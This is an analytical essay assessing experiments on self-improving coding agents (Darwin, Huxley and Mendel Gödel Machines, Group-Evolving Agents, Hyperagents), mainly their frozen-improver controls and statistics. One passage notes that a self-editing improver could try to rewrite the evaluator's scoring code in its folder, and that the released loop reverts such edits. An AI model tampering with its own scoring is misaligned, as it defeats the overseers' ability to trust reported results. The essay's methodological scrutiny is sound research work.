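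As in the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run, one model did the editing and another solved the tasks. In the main runs on SWE-bench, GPT-5 did the editing and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large Qwen coding model did the editing and a smaller one solved the tasks. The correlations probably come from these runs, so some of the mismatch between coding ability and improving ability may be due to differences between the two models.

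I think the table is good evidence that a single benchmark score is a poor guide to which agent to edit next, but weaker evidence that an agent's skill at coding can differ from its skill at editing agents.

### Better scores by two tasks, at a much lower cost

Wang and colleagues then compared the three searches, allowing each up to 800 attempts at benchmark tasks. "CPU-hours" are the hours of processor time each search reserved.

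| | SWE-bench score | SWE-bench CPU-hours | Polyglot score | Polyglot CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

All three started from the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed agent. This makes the comparison fairer but changes the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Robeyns and colleagues started from a more elaborate agent that could delegate work to sub-agents. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's SWE-bench run also hit repeated errors after 360 attempts because its queries had become too long for the model.

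The Huxley-Gödel Machine beats the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks on each benchmark. The SWE-bench set has 60 tasks, and the Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59. With only one reported score per method, chance could easily produce leads of this size.

The savings in CPU-hours are much larger, at 2.4 times on SWE-bench and 6.9 times on Polyglot. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine also runs edits and tests in parallel, starting a new job whenever a processor becomes free, so the savings don't show that it picks better parents.

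The Huxley-Gödel Machine also spreads its tests over more agents. It creates a new agent only while the number of agents is at most `N^0.6`, where `N` is the number of tests so far, which allows about 55 agents in 800 tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each promising child on all 60 tasks, so the same budget would cover only 13 agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine may therefore have had several times as many edits to choose from, and no arm isolates the effect of choosing parents by clade.

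In a larger run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. With GPT-5, that agent scored 57.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, against 56.7% for the best officially checked human-designed agent, which ran on Claude 4 Sonnet. The "human-level" claim in the paper's title is based on this comparison. The result is good for the target agent, but nobody measured how well that agent edits other agents.

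### Good descendants can come from good code

When an agent edits itself, its child inherits most of its code, including whatever already helps with the benchmark. The child also becomes an editor with much the same tools. Clade metaproductivity combines the effects of both inheritances.

Suppose agent C scores 50% and each edit in its line adds 2 points, while agent D scores 40% and each edit in its line adds 5. After one edit, C's child scores 52% and D's scores 45%, so C's clade looks better although D is the better improver. D's line overtakes C's only at the fourth edit, 60% to 58%. Which agent has the higher CMP therefore depends on the remaining budget.

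Comparing descendants with the agent they came from would remove C's head start, but it would favor weak agents, which are easier to improve than strong ones. Some code is also easier for any editor to build on. An agent with clear logs and separate files for each tool might have excellent descendants even if the original seed wrote every edit.

A frozen-improver control addresses this directly, because `g_0` does all the editing while children still inherit code. But it gives only one estimate for the whole run and can't show which agents were good editors. CMP assigns a value to each agent, so the search can use it to choose parents. CMP also gives a reason why a control's result may depend on the selection rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 11-point lead over its frozen version might have been larger if the search had chosen better editors.

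Wang and colleagues ran no frozen arm. Clade estimates would still be useful in one, since some code would still be more promising than the rest. If a frozen arm with their parent selection also reached about 56.7% on SWE-bench, the method would be a good way to find code to build on, but there would be no evidence that self-editing helped.

Researchers could also compare how well agents' scores predict their descendants' performance in the two arms. If the correlation were equally strong when `g_0` made every edit, most of it would come from inherited code. The published logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine's control may be enough for a first attempt.

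One could compare A and B as editors by having each edit the same third agent and comparing the results. Zhang and colleagues later used this idea in *Hyperagents*. Their measure, imp@k, is the gain that a fixed improver achieves on a given starting agent within k edits.

Wang and colleagues describe one change that seems to make an agent a better improver, in which the agent revises its own code several times within a single edit. They suggest that this creates "arbitrary levels of meta-improvement". But the code they print only diagnoses errors after a failed test and records messages such as "Would attempt to install Python module", without repairing them. Evidently, an agent can add code meant to improve its editing and still edit no better than before.

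### Group-Evolving Agents share evidence between branches

In the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, an agent can't learn from what happened in another branch of the family tree. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its outer loop picks two parents at a time, favouring agents that score well and solve different tasks from their nearest neighbours. Both parents' records, including earlier code changes and the log of a failed task, go into a shared pool. OpenAI's o1 reads the pool and proposes changes for each parent, and each parent then edits itself.

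The comparison system was a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which o1 sees only one parent's records. It ran for twice as many iterations, so both systems produced the same number of agents. Group-Evolving Agents scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.7% for the comparison system, and 88.3% against 68.3% on Polyglot.

The SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% matches 34 correct answers out of 60, but no whole number out of 500. A score of 71.0% matches 355 out of 500, but no whole number out of 60. If the task sets differ, the 14-point gap partly reflects that difference.

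Weng and colleagues did not run a frozen arm. Both systems edit themselves and use the same fixed o1 for diagnosis, so the gap between them estimates the value of sharing records. They found that the best agent from the group search combined eight of nine useful tools, while the best agent from the comparison run combined five. The tools it lacked had appeared in other branches of that run and stayed there. A frozen seed could also combine tools from several branches if it received the same pool.

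They also switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 during the runs, for the last third of the SWE-bench iterations and the last half on Polyglot. A steeper rise late in either run could therefore come from the stronger model. A frozen arm would need the same switch at the same point. By their cost estimates, that arm would have added about $1,500 on Polyglot and $13,000 on SWE-bench.

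In one of their experiments, they put a bug into an agent's own code and counted the iterations until it was fixed. Over five trials, the average was 1.4 for the group system and 5.0 for the comparison system. But the broken agent in the group system could use the records of a working partner. The trials show how much those records help, and the group system's editor might have been no better than the comparison system's.

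### The Mendel Gödel Machine's ablation removes evidence, not self-editing

A successor from August 2026, the *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents. Besides edits based on a single failure, it has two kinds that compare attempts:

- Reaction-norm mutation shows the editor one agent's attempts at two tasks, at least one of them a failure. The editor looks for a weakness that appears in both, or for a difference that explains why only one failed.
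- Cross-lineage hybridization shows the editor two agents' attempts at the same task. If only one agent solved it, the agent that failed edits its own code to adopt what worked for the other. It doesn't copy the other agent's files.

Both names come from genetics. A reaction norm is the range of traits that one genotype produces in different environments.

The ablation ran on about 60 Polyglot tasks with a small Qwen model, and each search had a budget of 200 task attempts. The table includes the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score from the paper's main comparison, which had the same budget. It also gives the number of correct answers assuming 59 tasks, a total that fits the percentages.

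| Version | Polyglot score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 50.8% | 30 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 77.9% | 46 |
| Mendel, without reaction-norm mutation | 79.7% | 47 |
| Mendel, without hybridization | 74.6% | 44 |
| Full Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2% | 55 |

Removing either kind of edit lowers the score by 8 or 11 tasks, to about the level the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached with neither. If these results are accurate, neither kind helps on its own, but the two together add 15 points. That would be surprising but possible. However, the paper acknowledges that it ran few independent searches, and one lucky run of the full system would produce the same pattern.

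Agents edit themselves in all the evolved versions, so no arm of the ablation freezes the improver. The ablation tests whether an editor benefits from comparing attempts. If `g_0` also reached about 93% when given the same pairs of attempts, self-editing would have added nothing.

The agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine evolved on Polyglot gained 27 points on that benchmark, but on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, it scored 13.3% against the seed's 16.7%. This apparent decline is uncertain because the set of tasks was small. Editing an agent's code is also repository work, so a large gain on Polyglot's short exercises may be a poor measure of how well an agent can edit its successor.

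The theory in the *Mendel Gödel Machine* paper explains the gains without assuming that the improver gets better. It models an agent as 100 parts, some faulty, with each task depending on five. If one faulty part causes a failure, an editor that sees only that failure has a one-in-five chance of targeting the right part. If the editor sees two failed tasks that share the faulty part, its chance rises to at least 86%, because such tasks have about 1.16 parts in common on average. Once the editor targets the faulty part, its chance of repairing it is the same for every agent. The simulations also give each kind of edit a fixed chance of success throughout the run, so a frozen improver would produce the same faster progress they predict.

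## Hyperagents: freezing the improver outside coding

Outside coding, there is little reason to expect an agent with a better score to be better at editing code. An agent can get better at judging research papers, for example, without getting better at editing Python. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues deal with this by giving each agent a separate improver, which the agent can also rewrite.

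Hyperagents also includes a frozen-improver control. In the version dated 3 November 2026, the full system clearly beat the control at reviewing papers and at designing rewards for a simulated robot. But the seed improver was very basic, which may explain most of the gap. Another system used a fixed instruction step that people had written for these tasks. It came much closer to the full system, and their scores did not differ significantly.

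### One program that contains both agents

A hyperagent is a folder of Python code that contains a target agent and an improver. The seed's target agent passes the task to a language model in a single call and returns the answer. The seed's improver is a model with a Bash shell and a file editor, and its whole prompt is "Modify any part of the codebase at", followed by the folder's location. Since the folder contains both agents, one edit can change either or both.

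The outer loop works much as it does in the Darwin Gödel Machine. With `A` for the archive, the two arms are

- full system: `child = p.modify(p, A)`
- frozen improver: `child = g_0.modify(p, A)`

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 first diagnosed the parent's failures. Hyperagents uses no separate model for this, so the control also freezes how the improver chooses what to change.

Some things stay fixed in both arms:

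- the language models
- the evaluator, which scores the agents
- the task data
- the number of iterations
- the rule for choosing parents

The improver could still try to edit the scoring code, because it is in the same folder. According to a guide on the documentation platform Mintlify, the outer loop in the released code undoes any such changes after each edit.

The rule for choosing parents again favours agents with high scores and few working children, but it now compares each agent's score with the average of the three best agents instead of the fixed 0.5 used in the Darwin Gödel Machine. When scores are high, the old rule gives good agents similar weights. If the best agents score 0.8, it gives them a weight of 0.95 and an agent at 0.7 a weight of 0.88, before adjusting for children. The new rule gives them 0.5 and 0.27, so it still clearly favours the better agents.

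### Reviewing papers and rewarding robots

In the paper-review task, an agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether the conference accepted it. GPT-4o makes the predictions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet edits the code. The training, validation and test sets each contain 100 papers.

In the robot task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet does both jobs. The agent writes a reward function, code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns by trial and error. The goal is to make the robot walk forward during the search, and to get its torso as high as possible in the final test. Directly rewarding height teaches the robot to stand tall, which scores 0.348. Jumping can score higher, but the reward function has to allow the robot to crouch first.

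Zhang and colleagues ran every arm five times, and each run covered both tasks together for 100 iterations. They picked the best agents by validation score for paper review and by training score for robots, then scored them on the test tasks. This avoids a problem with the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot scores, where luck on the search tasks inflated the winning agent's result.

| Arm | Paper review | Robot reward |
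|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Frozen improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Self-editing, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM-custom | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

These are medians with 95% intervals. DGM-custom is a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that Zhang and colleagues adapted by hand to the new tasks.

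On robots, the full system's gain of 0.312 over the seed splits almost evenly:

`0.372 − 0.060 = (0.213 − 0.060) + (0.372 − 0.213)`

Search with the frozen improver gives 0.153, and letting the improver change adds 0.159. On paper review, the frozen improver's median gain is zero, so self-editing accounts for all of the gain. Self-editing without an archive also has a median gain of zero on this task. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, no arm both freezes the improver and removes the archive.

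### What five runs can show

Zhang and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. They drew five scores at random from the five runs, with repeats allowed, took the median, and did this 1,000 times. With so few runs, the interval spans the full range from the worst run to the best. The worst run is the median whenever it is drawn at least three times, which happens 5.8% of the time, and a 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end. The individual scores they report for a later experiment on grading maths solutions are consistent with this, since every interval there extends from the lowest score to the highest.

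The full system's worst run beat the frozen improver's best run on both tasks, scoring 0.590 against 0.130 on paper review and 0.355 against 0.348 on robots.

The paper reports p < 0.05 for both comparisons and names the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test pairs runs from the two arms and ranks the differences by size. If the arms were equally good, each of the five differences would be as likely to favour one arm as the other, giving 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. The most extreme pattern, in which all five favour the full system, has probability 1/32, or about 0.031. A two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

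An exact two-sided test on five pairs therefore can't give a p-value below 0.05. Zhang and colleagues don't state which version of the test they used. A one-sided test would give 0.031. A two-sided test based on a normal approximation would give about 0.043, or 0.059 with the usual correction for small samples.

I think this is a problem with the reporting more than with the result. Pairing the runs makes little sense, because the third run of one arm has no connection to the third run of the other. An unpaired rank test suits the data better. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and only two put the five highest scores in one group, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, on each task. The difference between the arms is very unlikely to be chance, although five runs per arm are too few to estimate its size precisely.

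### The zero on paper review is a formatting failure

The seed scores 0.0 on paper review because its answers aren't in the required format. Judging by the code changes printed in *Hyperagents*, the seed's prompt contains the paper and asks for a "response", but doesn't mention accepting or rejecting the paper. GPT-4o might reply with a thoughtful summary and still score zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the format problem and write that part of the early improvement consists of learning the task interface.

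Most of the full system's score of 0.710 probably comes from giving a readable answer. In one run, an agent that accepted 99% of the papers was right 49% of the time, so about half of the papers in the data had actually been accepted. An agent could score around 0.5 by answering "accept" every time. On this estimate, judging the papers adds only about 0.2. The best run of the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.510, which is about what an agent with the right format and no judgement would get.

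At least three of the five frozen runs ended at zero, and the best, which scored 0.130, must still have produced mostly unreadable answers. The control mainly tested whether the seed improver could discover the required answer format in 100 iterations. It usually couldn't, although adding one sentence to the target agent's prompt would have fixed the problem.

The formatting failure may have lowered the frozen improver's robot score too. Each new agent first attempts ten papers and three reward functions. If it scores zero on either task, the outer loop skips the remaining tests for both and counts them as zeros. Suppose an agent's reward functions score 0.8 on walking but its paper verdicts are unreadable. The three skipped robot trials, out of six, count as zeros and cut its robot score to 0.4. Averaging that with zero for paper review leaves 0.2, so the outer loop would rarely choose the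 agent as a parent.

A fairer test of self-editing would start both arms from a target agent that already answers "accept" or "reject". The scores would then begin near 0.5, and any gap between the arms would reflect better judgement. Running the robot task separately would remove the other distortion.

### How little the seed improver had to work with

The seed improver's prompt doesn't mention a goal, a task or a score. Zhang and colleagues write that the improver receives the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left. But in the code reproduced on Mintlify, the improver's function receives both and leaves them out of the prompt. The model might find the results while exploring with Bash, but it has no instruction to look for them.

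Hyperagents describes the seed's approach as "blind modification" and says that the full system replaced it with edits based on data. One evolved improver reads the ten most recent result files, calculates the success rate and puts it in the prompt. It also tells the model to look for weaknesses in the code and the results. A programmer would probably have included both features in a first draft, and a frozen improver with the same prompt could use them from the first iteration.

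Hyperagents again presents the control as a replication of Meta Agent Search. But the fixed improver that Hu and colleagues used had much more information, because it worked from the archive of tested agents.

Some of the frozen improver's edits may also have had no effect on the control's results. Its prompt allows it to change any part of the code, including the child's improver, which never runs in the control. If a third of the edits (an invented figure) changed only improver code, the control would effectively have had about 67 iterations instead of 100.

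Such edits could do harm, since the released code rejects a child whose improver no longer loads. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this problem, which is inferred from their pseudocode and the seed's prompt rather than from measurements. They published the logs and code changes from their runs, so other researchers could count the wasted edits. A better control would tell the frozen improver to change only the target agent.

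The arms also aren't matched on compute. Each iteration is one attempt to create an agent, and an evolved improver can make more model calls per attempt than the seed does, up to a time limit. In the full system, 100 iterations of editing used about 33 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), or about 330,000 per edit. The paper gives no separate figure for the control. Some of the gap could therefore come from more computation per edit, as with the extra batches in STOP's evolved improver.

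### A hand-written instruction makes a large difference

The original Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed instruction step, which in the coding runs was o1's diagnosis. The prompt for this step is about making the agent better at coding, so it is little help with reviewing papers. For DGM-custom, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompt to include the task description, a report on the results, and the code of both the target agent and the coding agent that makes the edits. The model can then propose a change to either agent.

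This one hand-written change raised the median from 0.0 to 0.590 on paper review and from 0.0 to 0.348 on robots. The robot gain is more than twice the full system's 0.159 gain over the frozen improver.

The frozen improver's worst run on robots scored 0.180, while the best run of the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own coding agent, scored 0.090. The frozen improver did better even though it had almost no instructions, but the Darwin Gödel Machine was following instructions meant for another task.

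Zhang and colleagues read the control as evidence that the full system's gains come partly from a better improver. That reading is right but limited. When the system started from this seed, letting the improver change helped a great deal, and people didn't have to write new instructions for each task. This could be very useful in practice.

The size of the gap is much harder to interpret. The full system's median was 0.120 above DGM-custom's on paper review and 0.024 above it on robots, and neither difference was statistically significant. If people can come this close to the full system by writing one good prompt, the control may mostly show that the seed improver was poor. Self-editing would then be a way to recover from a bad start, which requires only a one-time improvement.

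DGM-custom can't settle this because it is only partly frozen. Its instruction step is fixed, but the coding agent that carries out the instructions still edits itself. The table groups the arms by what determines the changes and whether the editor can evolve. Each cell gives the paper-review median, then the robot median.

| What directs the edits | Editor can change | Editor frozen |
|---|---|---|
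| The improver's own choice | 0.710 / 0.372 | 0.0 / 0.213 |
| Fixed instructions written for coding | 0.0 / 0.0 | not reported |
| Fixed instructions written for these tasks | 0.590 / 0.348 | not reported |

The bottom-right cell would be the most informative. If a fully frozen DGM-custom also scored around 0.59 and 0.35, good instructions rather than self-editing would explain most of the full system's performance. If it stayed near zero on paper review, the weak-seed objection would be much weaker, because even good instructions would need an editor that improves. The released code has a setting for this arm, `dgm_custom+no_selfimprove`, which another Mintlify page lists among the baselines.

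The full system may still be better than DGM-custom. At least three of its five runs beat every DGM-custom run on paper review, and in robotics each of its runs beat at least three of DGM-custom's. Zhang and colleagues also report that the full system's agents almost always got the robot to jump, while DGM-custom's often got it to stand tall. Five runs per arm are too few to treat a non-significant difference as evidence that the two systems are equal.

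A smaller experiment gave a similar result to the comparison with DGM-custom. Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The average score across both tasks was 0.428 when the choice stayed random, 0.491 when agents could edit the rule, and 0.532 with the usual hand-written rule. These differences weren't statistically significant either. Editing seemed to improve on random choice, but the fixed rule that people had carefully designed did at least as well as editing.

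### No frozen improver on coding

Zhang and colleagues also ran the full system on Polyglot, with the same models and number of iterations (80) as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They report no frozen arm for this benchmark and compare the results only with the earlier system's published scores.

| | Search tasks, seed | Search tasks, best agent | Full benchmark, seed | Full benchmark, best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
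| Hyperagents, median of 5 runs | 14.0% | 34.0% (30.0–38.0%) | 8.4% | 26.7% (23.1–28.0%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, main run | 14.0% | 38.0% | 14.2% | 30.7% |

Zhang and colleagues reasonably call the gains comparable. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained slightly more on the search tasks (24 points against 20), and the hyperagents gained slightly more on the full benchmark (18.3 points against 16.5). There is therefore no sign on Polyglot that letting agents change how they choose edits works better than using a fixed, hand-written step. However, the hyperagents achieved comparable gains without that step, and so without o1 to diagnose their failures.

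The Darwin Gödel Machine's control reached 28.0% on the search tasks, below all five hyperagent runs. This control can't replace the missing frozen-editor run for hyperagents, because its frozen editor worked from o1's diagnoses, while a frozen hyperagent editor would have to choose its own edits.

Coding would suit the frozen-improver control because the seed already solves some of the tasks, so the result wouldn't depend on discovering an answer format. The guide on Mintlify lists Polyglot as a supported task and the frozen improver as a setting, so the control can probably be run on Polyglot without changes to the released code.

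## Hyperagents: evolved improvers transferred and held fixed

The frozen-improver control in *Hyperagents* compares the final scores of two long searches, and the result is hard to interpret because the seed is weak. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues froze improvers from finished runs and allowed each one 50 edits on a task not used in its evolution. These improvers raised the score from zero to a median of 0.630, while the seed improver usually left it at zero.

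STOP's transfer test was similar but used a single evolved improver. The hyperagent test used five and is the best evidence so far that self-editing can produce a better improver. But an improver that gets better once may not keep getting better, and a further experiment on that question was inconclusive.

### What imp@k measures

Let `M` be an improver, `A` the target agent it starts from, `G` the outer loop and `T` a set of tasks. Then

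`imp@k(M, A, G, T) = max Evaluate(A', T) − Evaluate(A, T)`

where the maximum is over the target agents `A'` that `M` produces in `k` edits of `A` and its descendants. If `A` scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.55, imp@50 is 0.35.

Taken literally, this formula can overstate improvement because of luck. Suppose all 50 new agents have a true accuracy of 60%. On a 100-question test, each score has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, so the best of the 50 would score about 71% on average. Zhang and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing the best agent on separate validation questions and then reporting its test score.

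`M` stays frozen during the measurement so that it makes all `k` edits and the gain reflects its own skill. Otherwise, a poor improver might happen to write a good one on its tenth edit, and the good one would make the remaining 40.

That skill is editing target agents. A compounding gain also requires improvers that are good at editing improvers, which may be a different skill, as Zelikman and colleagues warned about STOP. An improver could have a high imp@k and still write worse successors.

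The measure also counts a gain from 0.7 to 0.8 the same as one from 0.0 to 0.1, although the first is usually much harder. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it doesn't affect their comparisons, which start from matched conditions. Their argument is reasonable for the transfer test, where nearly every run starts at zero.

Because only the best agent counts, imp@50 barely distinguishes a reliable improver from an erratic one. If each edit has an independent 5% chance of producing a good agent, 92% of 50-edit runs will contain at least one. An improver that succeeds on half of its edits would score only slightly higher.

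### Fifty edits on Olympiad grading

The new task comes from IMO-GradingBench, a set of solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with grades from human experts. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced it along with ProofAutoGrader, a grader that uses a detailed prompt written by people. The agent receives each solution with the problem, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. The agent's score is the share of its grades that match the experts'. OpenAI's o4-mini does the grading, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet edits the code.

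Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five full-system runs on paper review and robots. All five hyperagents scored 0.0 on grading before the test. Zhang and colleagues also took agents from the DGM-custom runs, in which people had adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's instruction step to those two tasks. The table gives the median imp@50 over five runs.

| Frozen improver | What directs its edits | imp@50 | 95% interval |
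|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | its own choice | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| From hyperagent runs | its own choice | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |
| Seed | fixed instruction step | 0.0 | 0.0–0.0 |
| From DGM-custom runs | fixed instruction step | 0.0 | 0.0–0.010 |

The difference between the first two rows is large and statistically significant, but the zeros again come from answers in the wrong format. Early agents also tended to solve the maths problem instead of grading the solution they were given.

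A grader can score well above zero without any mathematical judgement. According to an estimate in one evolved grader's prompt, about 35% of solutions deserve 7 points and another 35% deserve 0, so a grader that always gave 7, or always gave 0, would score about 0.35. On this estimate, more than half of the 0.630 comes from simply giving a readable grade. None of the graders selected from the seed improver's 250 edits, made over five runs, reached 0.35.

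The evolved improvers clearly found something the seed couldn't. The test is less informative about how well they improve an agent that already gives valid answers.

The DGM-custom result is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these agents' earlier gains depended on instructions customized for each task, and that the agents had not become better at improving others. The first conclusion is plausible. The second is less certain, because the paper's description suggests that this test used the original instruction step, which was written for coding. Even an agent that was excellent at improving others would struggle to produce a maths grader from such instructions.

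Rewriting this step helped a lot on paper review, so the DGM-custom improvers might also do much better at grading if their instructions described the grading task. Until someone tests that, their result of zero is weak evidence about their editing skill.

### Moving the improver without its target agent

A transferred hyperagent contains two evolved parts, the improver and the target agent. The 0.630 could therefore come from a better improver or from a target agent that is easier to turn into a grader. Zhang and colleagues tested this by transferring each part separately.

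Each transferred hyperagent consists of the seed plus a series of code changes. They sorted these changes by the file each one affected. To transfer only the improver, they removed every change to the target agent, which returned it to the seed version. To transfer only the target agent, they removed every change to the improver. They then ran 50 edits on maths grading, restoring the improver to its starting version before each edit.

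| Evolved part transferred | Median imp@50 (95% interval) | The five runs, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 |
| Target agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
| Improver only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the improver. The medians in the last two rows differ by one question out of 100, and the means are both 0.606. So an evolved target agent added nothing on average when the improver was also evolved.

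The worst run with only the improver transferred scored 0.55, above the best run with neither part transferred, which scored 0.13. Again, as in the main control, the two groups don't overlap, so the exact two-sided p-value is about 0.008.

This is stronger evidence about the improver than the final scores in the main control, because the improvers, the target agents and the archive all change together during a long self-editing search. A high final score may come from better improvers, or from the search finding code that any editor could build on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's scores for an agent's descendants have the same ambiguity.

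The "neither" and "improver only" rows start with the same target agent and use the same outer loop, task and number of edits. The improver stays fixed during the test in both rows, so the only planned difference is the improver's code. The "target agent only" row tests the competing explanation, that the search had found good code to build on.

That explanation is partly right. In one run, the seed improver started from an evolved target agent and reached 0.56, beating two of the ten runs that had an evolved improver. That agent may already have had a clear way of handling unfamiliar tasks, so the seed improver needed to find only one more change. Five runs are too few to tell how often this happens.

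Sorting changes by file may not fully separate the two parts, because an evolved program can contain files that both agents use, such as a memory tool. It's unclear which side of the experiment received these shared files.

`k` is also a count of edits, regardless of how much computation each one takes, so some of the evolved improvers' advantage may come from extra computation, as in the main control. Zhang and colleagues list comparisons at matched compute as future work.

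### Choosing which hyperagents to transfer

Each source run produced many hyperagents, and Zhang and colleagues didn't simply take the one with the highest score. They chose the one whose descendants had improved most, giving less weight to distant descendants. The growth score of agent `i` is

`G(i) = (1/|D(i)|) × Σ (α_j − α_i) × 0.6^dist(i,j)`, summed over the descendants `j` in `D(i)`

Here `α` is an agent's score on the source tasks, and `dist(i,j)` is the number of edits between agents `i` and `j`. A child's improvement counts at 60% of its size, a grandchild's at 36% and a great-grandchild's at about 22%. Only agents with at least three descendants were eligible.

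Suppose agent X scores 0.20, with two children at 0.50 and a grandchild at 0.60. Its growth score is `(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.36) / 3`, or about 0.17. Agent Y scores 0.60 and has three children, at 0.65, 0.70 and 0.70, which gives it a growth score of 0.05. The rule picks X, although every descendant of Y scores higher than every descendant of X.

This is a sensible way to look for good improvers, but it favours agents that start out weak. An agent that scores zero and has three children that all reach 0.50 gets a growth score of 0.30, higher than either X or Y. On paper review, the easiest way to make this jump was to fix the answer format. The rule may therefore have favoured improvers good at discovering formats, which is also the first thing the maths task requires.

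The selection used no maths scores, so it didn't favour improvers for doing well on the test. However, the 0.630 describes the most promising improver from each run, and a randomly chosen one might do worse.

### What the evolved improvers contain

The evolved improvers had added tools for keeping track of their own edits, although nobody had asked for them. Zhang and colleagues mainly credit two of these for the transfer results:

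- **Performance tracking:** A program records the score of each generation on each task. It can then compare the average of the latest five scores with the average of the five before them, to see whether recent edits have helped.
- **Persistent memory:** A file stores dated notes that the improver can read before later edits. One note compared a paper reviewer that was right 63% of the time but rejected too many papers with a more balanced one at 61%, and suggested combining them. A later note recorded that accuracy had fallen to 52% after an edit made the reviewer far too lenient.

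Other additions included reusable prompt templates and a check that warns the improver when nearly all of an agent's answers are the same. One improver's prompt also recommended fundamental changes when more than five iterations remained, and smaller, safer ones after that. In a 50-edit test, this switch could affect only the last few edits.

These features could plausibly help with almost any task. A scoring record, for example, is as useful for a maths grader as for a paper reviewer. But Zhang and colleagues identified the likely causes by reading the code. They did not remove one feature at a time to see whether the transfer score fell.

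Hyperagents froze the improver by restoring it to its starting version before each edit, which raises a further problem for the explanation based on memory. If this also deleted any notes from earlier edits, the memory tool couldn't have helped the improver learn during the test, and a simpler feature, such as reading the latest results, probably produced most of the gain. If the notes were kept, the improver's code was frozen but its notes kept accumulating, much as the archive grew in Meta Agent Search.

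Notes from the original run may have helped too. One lesson from a paper-review run was that language models respond better to structured procedures than to instructions about attitude, such as "be rigorous". This would help with writing a maths grader. If the transfer included such notes along with the code, part of the advantage was knowledge about prompting, and the scores may overstate how much the editing procedure itself improved.

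Running the transferred improvers with an empty memory would test this. A second arm could give the seed improver only an instruction to read the latest results before each edit. If that arm also reached about 0.6, the instruction alone would reproduce most of the improvers' gains from evolution.

### Two hundred more iterations of self-editing

Zhang and colleagues had so far held the transferred improvers fixed. To test whether their gains would compound, they let the improvers edit themselves again for 200 iterations while working on maths grading. They compared these runs with self-editing runs of the same length that started from the seed.

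The runs from transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (interval 0.550 to 0.720), and the runs from the seed reached 0.610 (interval 0.510 to 0.680). The difference was not statistically significant.

| Improver at the start | Frozen, 50 edits | Frozen, 200 edits | Self-editing, 200 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0 | not reported | 0.610 |
| Evolved | 0.630 | not reported | 0.640 |

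Moving from 50 frozen edits to 200 self-editing iterations brought a gain of 0.610 for the seed but only 0.010 for the evolved improvers, despite the 150 extra attempts. A one-off gain would produce this pattern. Once an improver can read results and keep records, further changes to it may not matter much, and the runs from the seed would catch up after developing similar features.

The evolved improvers' scores may instead have been close to a ceiling. ProofAutoGrader scored 0.670 on the same 100 test questions. If good prompts and code can't get o4-mini much above that, even a far better improver could have scored only slightly higher.

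Zhang and colleagues argue that the 0.03 lead is meaningful despite its size because improvements are harder to achieve at higher scores. Such saturation can explain why a real advantage would look small, but it isn't evidence that the advantage is real, and a difference of this size could easily be chance.

The experiment could have detected only a very large effect. If the intervals run from the lowest score to the highest, as they do in the two-by-two experiment, the scores in each group of five runs span 0.17, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.07 between runs. With groups this small, the true difference would have to be roughly 0.15 for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting it. A difference that large would raise the score from 0.610 to about 0.76, well above anything Zhang and colleagues report on this task.

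Two results provide some evidence against a hard ceiling at 0.670. If the intervals are read the same way, the best self-editing run from a transferred hyperagent scored 0.720. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used ProofAutoGrader as the starting target agent and paired it with a transferred improver. After 200 iterations of self-editing, the best grader scored 0.700.

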